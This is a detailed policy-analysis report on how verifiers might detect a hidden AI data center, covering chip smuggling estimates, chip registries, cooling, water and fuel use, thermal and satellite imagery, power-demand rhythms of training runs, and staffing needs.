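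Support requests can reveal more than the parts themselves. To diagnose a fault in a large network, the vendor's engineers usually need error logs, software versions and details of how the machines connect, which together show roughly how big the cluster is. A firmware download alone reveals much less, because thousands of ordinary customers download the same files.

Private companies hold most of this evidence, and an employee may come forward before a government asks for it. Senator Warner's office (2026) announced in May that the US Senate had passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports. The bill still needed House approval.

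### Supply through smuggling

Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how much hardware can move without the manufacturer's knowledge. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity.

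Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with about 157,000 chips (equivalent to 282,000 H100s) that, according to indictments and press investigations, left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undiscovered cases. The second calculation multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a middleman. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Epoch AI averages the simulated results, giving more weight to the first method.

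The agreement between the two methods is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are very wide. The first method depends heavily on the assumed share of smuggling that becomes public, which has a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent. That median draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. At 10 percent, the true total is ten times the number of chips in known cases, while at 80 percent it is 1.25 times that number. For 2024 alone, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave an earlier median estimate of 140,000 chips, compared with 169,000 in Epoch AI's model.

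Filling the reference facility would take 15 percent of all the AI chips smuggled into China through 2025 on the median estimate, or a third on the lowest. A year of replacements at the middle rate would be about 0.6 percent of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At that size, the site's original chips would take 330 to 500 orders, and replacements would take 10 to 15 a year. A verifier who watches this market therefore has a fair chance of noticing the original purchase but very little chance of noticing the replacements.

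Such a purchase might be noticed if the buyer has nowhere to store or use so many servers. According to the indictment, this was true of the buyer in the largest known case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI converts that to about 80,000 chips, with more capacity than the whole reference facility. The charges are not proven, and one case doesn't show how often schemes of this size are detected.

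Most smuggled chips are probably used in ordinary Chinese data centers that have no reason to hide from their own government. The estimate shows that enough chips for a hidden site could get past US controls, but it is not evidence that such a site exists. A state that can buy chips legally or make its own would not need to smuggle them.

### Sales records and chip registries

A verifier can also compare the number of chips a company bought with the number it can show. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia accelerators. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is half the size of the reference facility. Missing chips may have an innocent explanation, such as delayed installation, but few everyday events at a data center gate would reveal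 so large a discrepancy.

This method works best for large purchases. Epoch AI describes an order of 2,400 chips that was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff. At the middle replacement rate, that order would last the reference facility nearly a year. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Customs declarations are less reliable, since smugglers can mislabel the goods. Grunewald and Fist add that US chip companies often do not know where their products end up. They propose that exporters notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, whenever a controlled chip crosses a border or changes owner.

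Global records of AI chips still have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. That limit is ten times the size of the reference facility. Epoch AI has traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, so a chip's location is often unknown even when its owner is known.

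A registry with regular location checks would narrow the gap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, favors a system in which servers at known locations send messages to a chip and time its replies. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. This can identify the chip's region but not its building. CSET would therefore add physical inspections, and make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. It expects the system to produce leads for investigators but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

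Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timing checks provide little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, a shortcoming that matters especially for spares. A boxed accelerator cannot respond to a message, so inspectors using a registry would have to open the boxes to distinguish a legitimate stock of spares from chips on their way to a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart also note that anyone who extracted the secret digital key a chip uses to prove its identity could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

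The chips in a hidden facility would probably not respond to a registry. The registry would then show that 100,000 chips had stopped responding, but not where they were. A verifier would still learn that there was something to look for and how large it might be. Replacements would later add a few thousand unresponsive chips a year, which a verifier would struggle to distinguish from chips that had broken or gone into storage.

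### Monitoring of chips in use

Few chips are monitored this way today. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it will require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers just over 100,000 accelerators, about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the products are still there.

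The new rule would not detect a hidden site directly, because the site's owner would not install the software. But it could make chips harder to divert from neoclouds, and a case like Megaspeed's might surface sooner if the company had to account for every chip.

A legal requirement could reach further. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips. Under its toughest option, a chip would have to signal its location when it comes online. In mid-November 2026, the bill was one of three chip bills that senators might add to the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told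 him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement two weeks later shows that at least some location checks are practical.

The US government is also looking at who uses chips remotely. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on November 16 about computing services from data centers in third countries. Such a rule could help a verifier learn what known data centers are doing, but it would not help find unknown ones.

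### Replacing a whole generation

Some owners will want to replace all their accelerators after a few years, long before most of them fail. The reference facility has only about an eleventh of the capacity of the largest known site, so repairing its H100s would not be enough for an owner who wanted to keep up with the frontier. Upgrading the facility would leave traces similar to those of building it.

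To match the site's capacity with B200s, the owner would need about 5,600 new servers, or 215 truckloads at one server per pallet. Removing the 12,500 old servers could take another 480 truckloads. If the work lasted three months, more than 50 trucks a week would visit the site, compared with about one a year for replacement modules at the middle rate. Installation crews would also come, and if the new servers needed liquid cooling, builders would have to add pipes and perhaps change the outdoor equipment.

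The purchase would also stand out in sales records, since 44,000 accelerators is nearly as many as appear to be missing from Megaspeed. If the owner sold the old chips, dealers would notice 100,000 used H100s coming onto the market at once. That is more than half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2024.

An owner who is content with the original capacity can skip the upgrade. Newer chips elsewhere do not reduce the size of the training runs that 100,000 H100s can complete in five years, and an agreement with a fixed limit on training would still apply to those runs. A verifier should therefore watch for an upgrade at any suspected site, but cannot assume that one will happen.

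## What do the cooling and power systems use up and give off?

Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the reference facility has to get rid of about 150 megawatts of heat for as long as it runs. Depending on its design, the cooling system may use almost no water or evaporate several million liters a day. Fuel use varies just as widely. By contrast, heat, noise and the rhythm of the power supply arise whenever the machines work, and the owner cannot postpone them.

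### From the chip to the outside air

In a standard H100 server, fans blow air over the chips, and the warm air then passes over coils filled with cold water. Newer AI servers bring liquid directly to the chips. Grizzel (2026), in *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers*, compares this to a car, in which coolant carries heat from the engine to the radiator. In a large liquid-cooled site, the heat usually passes through four stages:

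1. Coolant flows through a metal plate on the chip and absorbs its heat. According to the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, operators tend to favor water with 25 percent propylene glycol, known as PG25.
2. Pumps move the coolant to a heat exchanger, where it warms the water of a second loop through thin metal plates. The two liquids never mix, and Data Center Post notes that this lets operators control the chemistry of each loop separately.
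3. The second loop carries the heat to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. A refrigerant absorbs the heat as it evaporates and releases it as it condenses.
4. An air-cooled chiller uses fans to blow the heat straight into the outside air. Other chillers pass it to a further water loop that leads to a cooling tower. The US Department of Energy's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* describes this arrangement, in which evaporation in the tower carries the heat away.

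The second loop needs a flow of about 3,600 liters a second to remove 150 megawatts of heat, if its water warms by 10 degrees Celsius on each pass. The same water recirculates, so a high flow rate does not imply a large water supply.

### What a closed loop uses up

OpenAI's site in Texas cools its eight buildings with a closed loop and air-cooled chillers. According to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), each building needs 1 million gallons (3.8 million liters) of water to fill the loop and about 50,000 gallons (190,000 liters) a year for maintenance. One such building closely matches the reference facility. Epoch AI estimates that each building has 103 megawatts of computing equipment and about 127,000 H100-equivalents, and its best estimate for the building's total power is 147 megawatts.

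Two other data center companies report similar amounts, Crusoe for its typical design (Bakane and Chan, 2026, *Water stewardship at our data centers*) and QTS for its own (QTS, 2026).

| Source | Site | First fill | Later use for cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe | One building at Abilene, 147 megawatts | 3.8 million liters | 190,000 liters a year |
| Bakane and Chan | Typical system, with a 200-megawatt site as the example | 6.4 million liters | About 19,000 liters for most repairs |
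| QTS | Typical building, power not stated | 2.3 million liters | None in normal operation |

Grizzel adds that Oracle fills its loops from tankers and tops them up only in abnormal conditions. Crusoe compares its yearly top-up to about half the water an average American household uses, which a water company would not find unusual. These companies have a reason to give low figures, because they want to reassure their neighbors about water. But even ten times Crusoe's figure would be less than evaporative cooling can use in half a day.

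The coolant in the racks needs more attention than the water outside. It contains corrosion inhibitors and usually an antifoam agent and a dye. In *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, Yaroch and Miller recommend sending 5 to 15 percent of the flow through a side filter that catches particles of 5 to 25 micrometers, so that the whole volume is filtered at least once a day. They expect a new system to need frequent filter changes because new pipes shed metal debris.

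They also advise operators to have the fluid analyzed every year and to record each loop's volume, the source of the fluid and everything they add to it. An inspector with those records could roughly estimate how much equipment the loops serve. Glycol purchases are less revealing. Even if all 3.8 million liters at an Abilene building were PG25, the yearly top-up would contain only about 48,000 liters of glycol, less than two tanker loads, and airports buy the same chemical to de-ice aircraft.

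### Refrigerant and mechanical spares

Chillers slowly leak refrigerant. The LEED green-building standard, as reproduced by LEEDuser, assumes 0.065 to 0.65 kilograms of refrigerant per kilowatt of cooling and a leak rate of 2 percent a year. At those rates, 150 megawatts of cooling would hold 10 to 98 tonnes of refrigerant and lose 0.2 to 2 tonnes a year. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Refrigerant Leak Report* (2023) assumes that air conditioning, including data center cooling, leaks 10 percent a year, which would raise the loss to 1 to 10 tonnes a year.

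The facility's refrigerant losses would not stand out much. The same report estimates that Washington State has about 68,000 air-conditioning units with at least 50 pounds of refrigerant each, and that together they lose nearly 2,100 tonnes a year. Even at the highest estimate, the reference facility would lose less than half a percent of that amount.

Fans, pumps and compressors also wear out. The air-cooled chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each. If a chiller of that kind removes 1.75 megawatts of heat, the reference facility needs 86 of them, with about 2,100 fans. If 5 percent of the fans were replaced each year, which is only a guess, the site would need about two new fans a week. It would also need a few pumps and compressors each year, and a large compressor can weigh a tonne.

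Most of these repairs can wait. Data Center Post describes cooling systems with one more pump than they need, so technicians can work on one while the others keep running. Few pump failures should therefore lead to urgent orders that attract a supplier's attention.

### Water for evaporative cooling

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.45 megajoules of heat, so removing 150 megawatts by evaporation alone takes 150 ÷ 2.45 = 61 liters a second, or 5.3 million liters a day. About 4,700 average American households use the same amount. Delivering that much by truck would take 160 tankers a day, so a site like this needs a large pipe, its own wells or a river.

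Actual use can be higher or lower. Evaporation leaves minerals behind in the tower, so operators regularly drain some of the water (blowdown) and replace it. Trane Technologies (2026), which makes cooling equipment, estimates that a 50-megawatt data center uses more than 475 gallons a minute. A 150-megawatt facility would use about 7.8 million liters a day at that rate, about 50% more than evaporation alone. Blowdown would account for the difference if the operator drained about one liter for every two that evaporated.

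EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, gives a much lower figure, about 340,000 gallons (1.3 million liters) a day for a 150-megawatt data center. A yearly average would be lower because the computers do not always run at full power and some systems evaporate water only in hot weather. A verifier who estimated a site's power from its annual water bill could therefore be wrong by a factor of four or more. Readings from the hottest days would reduce the error.

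Evaporative cooling needs a large, continuous supply of water, which the water company records, and discharges wastewater (blowdown) into a sewer or river. On cold days, vapor plumes may rise from the cooling towers. Power stations and refineries leave the same traces, but there are few of them and their locations are usually public.

A low water bill is hardly evidence that a site has no data center. Microsoft classifies 90 percent of its operating data centers as low- or zero-water designs and 10 percent as older sites with traditional cooling towers. EPRI estimates that liquid cooling combined with dry coolers, which release heat without evaporating water, can cut water use by more than 90 percent. This usually raises the electricity bill, because air removes heat less efficiently than evaporating water does.

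### Fuel

A site that made all its own power from diesel would be very hard to overlook. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* says large generators burn about 73 gallons (276 liters) per megawatt-hour. The company sells competing gas generators, but its figure implies an efficiency of about 36 percent, which is normal for a diesel engine. At that rate, generating 150 megawatts would take 1 million liters a day, or about 30 tanker loads. Gas turbines supplied by a pipeline would need no tankers, but the gas company's meter readings would record their fuel use.

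Most data centers take their power from the grid and use diesel only as a backup. A permit application to the Wisconsin DNR, the state's environmental regulator, lists 39 emergency generators of 3 megawatts each for one data center. The reference facility would need 50 of that size to cover its whole load.

Testing the diesel generators takes little fuel. *Diesel Generators*, from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), cites an American standard for critical infrastructure that requires a monthly run of at least 30 minutes, either at 30 percent load or at a load high enough to keep the exhaust hot. At 30 percent, 50 generators would produce 22.5 megawatt-hours a month and burn about 75,000 liters a year, which is two or three tanker loads. They might burn somewhat more because engines are less efficient at low load.

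Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace* reports that US rules allow diesel generators to run for no more than 100 hours outside emergencies. If all 50 generators ran at full power for that long, they would burn about 4 million liters of diesel.

According to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*, data centers can store enough fuel to run for up to 96 hours. For the reference facility, that would be about 4 million liters, enough for decades of monthly generator tests. Diesel deteriorates, so operators have to filter or replace it, but a verifier could still see no fuel deliveries for years at a site that is running normally.

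But after a day without grid power, the site would have to replace a million liters of fuel, and fuel companies would have a record of the order. Hospitals, telecom firms and declared data centers would be ordering fuel at the same time. Latitude Media counts more than 10,500 generators permitted for data centers in Virginia alone, with a combined capacity of 27,000 megawatts.

### Order books and lead times

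Chillers, transformers and large generators come from a limited number of manufacturers, and buyers often wait a long time for them. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone found that many critical parts come mostly or entirely from China and that many are on back orders of several years. It predicts that delivery times will "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts parts to its own data centers.

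Longer lead times are very weak evidence of a hidden site, because the worldwide building boom also lengthens them. Suppose lead times grow in 90 percent of years when nobody is diverting parts and in 95 percent of years when someone is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which would barely change a verifier's opinion. One site is also too small to affect the market. The reference facility's 50 generators are about half a percent of the number Virginia has permitted for data centers.

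An individual supplier's records are much more useful. The manufacturer of 86 large chillers knows their model, capacity and probably their address. It may also send its own technicians to service them. If that address has no factory or declared data center, the service contract is good evidence that something there needs explaining. Most of these records begin with the original purchase, during construction. Later orders for compressors or control boards show that the equipment is still in use, but a verifier can see those orders only with the supplier's help.

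Long lead times also give owners an ordinary reason to keep spares, such as an extra transformer bought at the start.

### Heat

Heat is harder to store than fuel or spare parts, so the site has to release it about as fast as the computers produce it. One day's heat from the reference facility would warm 310,000 cubic meters of water, or about 124 Olympic swimming pools, by 10 degrees. If air-cooled chillers warm the outside air by 12 degrees, their fans have to move about 10,000 cubic meters of air a second.

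A thermal satellite detects warm surfaces, such as chillers, roofs and transformers, but misses most of that warm air, which is nearly transparent to its camera. How well it detects the surfaces depends on its pixel size. The thermal camera on the US satellite Landsat-8 has pixels about 100 meters across. If chillers that are 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings fill 5 percent of a pixel, the whole pixel looks only about 1 degree warmer, a difference that a sunlit car park could also produce.

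The British company SatVu offers thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters, or about 800 pixels in the area of one Landsat pixel. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that such images reveal when a data center starts operating and which cooling units and parts of a substation are in use. This would be direct evidence of operation. But SatVu is advertising to investors and gives no error rates. Its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" cannot be literally true, because thick cloud blocks infrared light.

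SatVu illustrates its claims with a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows that electrical and cooling equipment is running but not what the computers are calculating. Each image also covers only 16 square kilometers, so surveying a country as large as China once would take about 600,000 images. For now, sharp thermal images are more useful for checking suspected sites than for finding new ones.

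Heat is harder to detect when it is released into water. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts released into very calm water would warm it by about 0.7 degrees, or 2.4 degrees in summer when only the top layer mixes. In most open coastal water, natural temperature changes would hide the effect. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from a Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and releases its heat at the surface. SatVu's newer satellite, HotSat-2, cannot measure sea temperature accurately because it lacks the necessary paired infrared channels.

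### Estimating power from cooling units

Ordinary satellite photographs can show how much heat a site is able to remove. Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling equipment and counts the units. It then estimates the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas turn the result into power:

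computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from equipment other than the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the total power a site uses to the power its computers use. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

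At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. Its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow in a permit document implies almost the same capacity.

The model's results range from 77 to 118 percent of other available estimates, but Epoch AI used some of those estimates to adjust the model, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is 150 megawatts, the true value would usually be between 107 and 210 megawatts.

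Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers and got an estimate of 1,500 megawatts, far too much for the size of the building. The method also fails on Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

The Federation of American Scientists points out that a satellite photograph does not show how fast the fans are turning, so even a perfect count of them gives only the site's capacity.

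### What photographs showed at Ajman and Memphis

The Federation's study covers one site under construction and one in operation, and photographs were much more useful for the first. That site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. The study could not test for traces of operation there because the data center had not opened.

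xAI's site in Memphis was already running. Images from October 2025 showed three substations, gas turbines, backup generators, cooling towers and chillers. By comparing the sizes of the substations, the analyst estimated that the newest could supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's plans. Epoch AI's calculations from the cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. These results describe only what the site could do.

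The photographs showed few signs of activity. Cars in the parking lot meant that staff were probably present, and a storage area suggested that construction or upgrades were continuing. The most useful sign was a change in the number of gas turbines, some of which xAI had run without permits. An aerial survey found 35 in spring 2025, and a satellite image in October showed 12. Repeated images can therefore reveal changes in how a site gets its power if the equipment is outdoors.

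The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are better for tracking construction than operation, because a finished site changes little from month to month. This conclusion is based on only two sites, but the same reason would apply to almost any data center. The Federation leaves thermal images to future research.

### Noise and vibration

Chiller fans and compressors are audible well beyond the fence. A large air-cooled chiller emits very roughly 100 decibels of sound power, and 86 of them would emit about 119. Over open ground, the sound level would be about 50 decibels at 1 kilometer, similar to a quiet conversation, and 35 or 40 at 3 kilometers. On a calm night in quiet countryside, people might hear a steady hum 3 kilometers away. Hills, wind or a busy road could shorten the range considerably.

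A continuous hum suggests that large machines are running day and night, but observers can't tell from it what the machines are for. A monthly generator test is louder and more distinctive, but hospitals and factories also test their generators.

Transformers emit a low tone at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the local power grid. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up this tone from a sunken 150-megawatt cluster 5 to 20 kilometers away. Their loudness estimate could be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction. Ships, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations make the same tone, so identifying the source would require more evidence, such as proof that it never moves and that nobody has declared an installation there.

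Pumps and compressors also shake the ground at steady frequencies that depend on how fast they turn. These vibrations fade quickly with distance, so a seismometer would need to be close to the site. A waterworks could produce a similar pattern. Vibration is therefore more useful for checking whether a known building is active than for searching a region.

### The rhythm of training

Training a large model makes a site's power demand rise and fall about once a second. In each cycle, the accelerators calculate at high power, then use less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter at the facility's power input could detect this cycle. In the paper's model, power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange, which would be a swing of roughly 30 megawatts at the reference facility.

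The rhythm is not perfectly regular. Each round lasts until the slowest accelerator finishes, so an overheated chip or a congested network link can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches to follow a signal as its frequency drifts.

The method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For each frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

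score = (total signal strength along the path − number of frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

Signal strength is the logarithm of the power at a frequency relative to the median for that frame. A real training run gets a high score because it gives a strong signal that shifts slowly in frequency. When a site is only answering users' requests, its power also varies, but no single path across frequencies stays strong for long.

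In simulations where the operator did not try to hide anything, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler fixed-frequency test detected 98 percent when the rhythm was steady but only 23 percent when it drifted by 0.4 hertz.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would cause about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a rule that combines a whole day's readings and has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day. Against the most effective disguise they tried, the method missed up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the day-long rule caught 87 percent of runs. In a small experiment, that disguise increased the computing needed for the same result by 93 percent.

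The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. Ordinary billing meters record energy over much longer intervals, so their data would not show the rhythm. The verifier would need to install a suitable meter, protect it from tampering and, ideally, record the site's normal power use when no training is running. To do this, the verifier would have to know where the site is and have the right to enter it.

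A regular cycle in a site's power demand does not prove that the site is training a model. Large batches of ordinary AI work can produce a similar pattern, and the power controls on one A100 chip produced a cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz. Training may also show no cycle, because some sites have equipment that smooths their demand to protect the grid.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the facility readings in their study. They based the training part of the simulation on published measurements, but they designed the model of ordinary AI use themselves and have not checked it against real data. On the one A100 they measured, the rhythm changed the power by only about 0.4 percent, because a single chip does not have to stop and exchange results with others. The accuracy figures therefore need testing at a working cluster.

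Electricity companies may already have some of the necessary data. Swings of tens of megawatts can disturb a power grid, so the company supplying the reference facility would have good reason to record them. A foreign verifier would need permission to see the records.

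## How many people does it take to run the site, and where do they live?

The reference facility would probably need 100 to 250 permanent staff, with 200 a reasonable working figure. Construction would take about 1,500 people at its peak. Staff at a site near a city would hardly affect the local housing market, but a remote site would need its own beds, kitchens and transport.

### Staff at real AI data centers

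The most useful recent staff count is from Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft (2026) reported nearly 550 full-time staff in June 2026, two months after bringing the equipment online. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the computers draw 369 megawatts, which implies about 149 staff per 100 megawatts. At its peak, the construction workforce was over 3,000 (Microsoft 2026).

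Figures for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, vary far more. The widely quoted figure of 57 jobs is a contractual minimum that the developer, Lancium, accepted in return for a limit on its property taxes (Quartz, 2026). The local development corporation expected 100 high-skilled jobs from the first phase alone, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). That phase covers two of the eight buildings and about 206 megawatts of computing equipment, which would mean about 49 jobs per 100 megawatts. Oracle, which owns the chips, gives a much higher number. Its executive Pitcock (2026) writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that Oracle's sites typically employ more than a thousand people as they grow.

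Companies have a reason to promise few jobs in a contract and many in a press release. The count at Mount Pleasant is better evidence than either promise because it covers people who already work there.

Official figures from Virginia give a similar ratio for ordinary data centers. JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, estimated that Virginia's data centers had over 8,000 full-time employees and contractors in the 2023 fiscal year. The data centers used about 5,050 megawatts.

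The table adds two planned sites. Quartz gives the workforce for Meta's Louisiana site, and the Albuquerque Journal reports Oracle's forecast for the New Mexico site. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of both sites and of Abilene.

| Site | Power | Permanent staff | Staff per 100 MW | Peak builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 369 MW | Nearly 550 in June 2026 | 149 | Over 3,000 |
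| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 57 guaranteed; over 1,000 if it matches Oracle's typical site | 7; over 121 | About 4,000 |
| Meta's site in Louisiana | 1,632 MW planned | About 500 expected | 31 | About 5,000 |
| Oracle's site in New Mexico | 1,750 MW planned | Up to 1,500 expected | 86 | About 4,000 |
| All data centers in Virginia | 5,050 MW | Over 8,000 | 158 | About 1,500 for one building |

The Virginia figure covers total power, while the others cover only the computers. Adding cooling to the others would lower their ratios somewhat.

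Large sites seem to need fewer people per megawatt. Microsoft expects about 800 staff at Mount Pleasant after it finishes a second building in 2028. Epoch AI projects that the site's computing power will reach 2,263 megawatts that year. If those 800 people ran all of it, the ratio would fall to 35 people per 100 megawatts, although the projection may include further buildings with their own staff.

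A 150-megawatt site would need 46 people at Louisiana's ratio and 237 at Virginia's. The lower number is probably too low, because a small site cannot spread its guards and managers over as many megawatts. Floor area gives a check, since data center companies told JLARC that a typical building has one worker for every 5,000 square feet. The Texas Tribune (2026) gives Abilene's area as 4 million square feet, or about 500,000 for each of the eight buildings. One of those buildings closely matches the reference facility, so the floor-area ratio gives 100 workers.

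### What the staff do

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, because a week has 168 hours and one person works about 35 of them after leave and training. The roster below applies that rule to the reference facility. The roles come from JLARC, Pitcock and Microsoft (2025), but the numbers are only illustrative.

| Role | Posts filled day and night | Daytime staff | Total employees |
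|---|---|---|---|
| Server and network technicians | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| Electrical and cooling engineers, mechanics | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Guards | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Control-room operators | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Stores, cleaning and catering | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Managers, safety and training staff | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 19 | 55 | 150 |

On a weekday, 74 of these 150 people would be on site during the day, but only 19 at night. BizTimes reports that an early plan for Mount Pleasant also had more jobs during the day, with 330 on the first shift and 130 on the second.

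About half of a data center's workers are contractors, according to JLARC. They include electricians, pipefitters and guards who work full time at the site but are paid by other firms. Several companies would therefore have payroll records for workers at a hidden site.

A data center has very few workers for its size. JLARC reports one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers, which look similar from outside. A warehouse-sized building with a large power supply and about an eighth of a warehouse's staff is therefore suspicious, although highly automated factories and cryptocurrency mines also fit that description.

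Researchers do not need to be at the site, because they can start training runs, read the results and fix software over a network connection. Many of the engineers who watch for faults can also work remotely. Only the people who handle equipment, guard it or respond to a fire or a leak must be there.

Remote users still add to the number of people who know that the cluster exists. If 500 researchers and engineers used it for five years, they would add 2,500 person-years, more than the site's own staff would. They could reveal how much computing power they had used, but they might not know where the cluster was.

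### How far robots and AI agents reduce the staff

Operators' reports from 2026 show no fall in staffing from automation. In October 2025, Microsoft forecast about 500 employees and contractors for the first Mount Pleasant building by the end of 2026. It had nearly 550 by June and was still hiring. In January 2026, Oracle forecast up to 1,500 permanent jobs in New Mexico, twice the maximum of 750 that the site's developers had predicted. Neither Microsoft's June announcement nor Pitcock's article mentions savings from robots or AI agents. Both companies were trying to reassure local communities about jobs, so they had little reason to advertise such savings, although Microsoft's June figure counted people already at work.

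Robots also wouldn't change the total much, because replacing computer parts is a small share of the work. At the middle failure rates, the reference facility would replace about 160 accelerators, power supplies, drives and transceivers a week. If each took a technician two hours, including tests, the work would occupy about nine full-time employees. Reseating cables and checking suspect servers might double that. A robot that did all of it would save about 20 people out of 150 or 200, and the site would still need guards, electricians and mechanics.

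AI agents are better suited to reading logs, diagnosing faults and deciding which part to replace. Much of that work can already be done remotely, so agents would reduce remote staff more than on-site staff. A verifier should still expect staffing ratios to fall as robots improve. A site with 100 operators instead of 200 would need half as much housing for them and have half as many operators who could leak information.

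### Housing near a city

Construction crews put far more pressure on housing than operating staff do. Abilene, a city of over 100,000 people, had to approve new RV parks to house the crews. Quartz, citing *TIME*, reports that average monthly rents rose by $1,000 in a year. The share of the city housing authority's clients who found a home within 90 days fell from 80 percent before the project to half after the crews arrived.

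The effects reached other businesses too. Sales tax revenue in 2025 was 40 percent above the average of the previous four years. A local housebuilder told The Texas Tribune that each house was taking two months longer to build than before the data centers came.

A verifier could find most of these changes in public statistics without seeing the building, but they reveal only the construction phase. Even a thousand permanent employees would be less than 1 percent of Abilene's population, and the reference facility's 200 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary arrivals. Other booms also raise rents, and in Abilene an expansion at a nearby air force base was adding to the demand for homes.

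### What a remote site adds

If the site is far from any town, the owner has to provide everything a city would otherwise supply. Workers can live there with their families or come in rotation, and the two arrangements leave different traces.

If half of the 200 operators each brought a partner and one child, the settlement would have 400 residents, including 100 children who would need a school. It would also need a clinic, a shop and people to run them. It would have streets, lights and a sewage works, like a small mining town but without the mine, and the residents' relatives would know roughly where they live.

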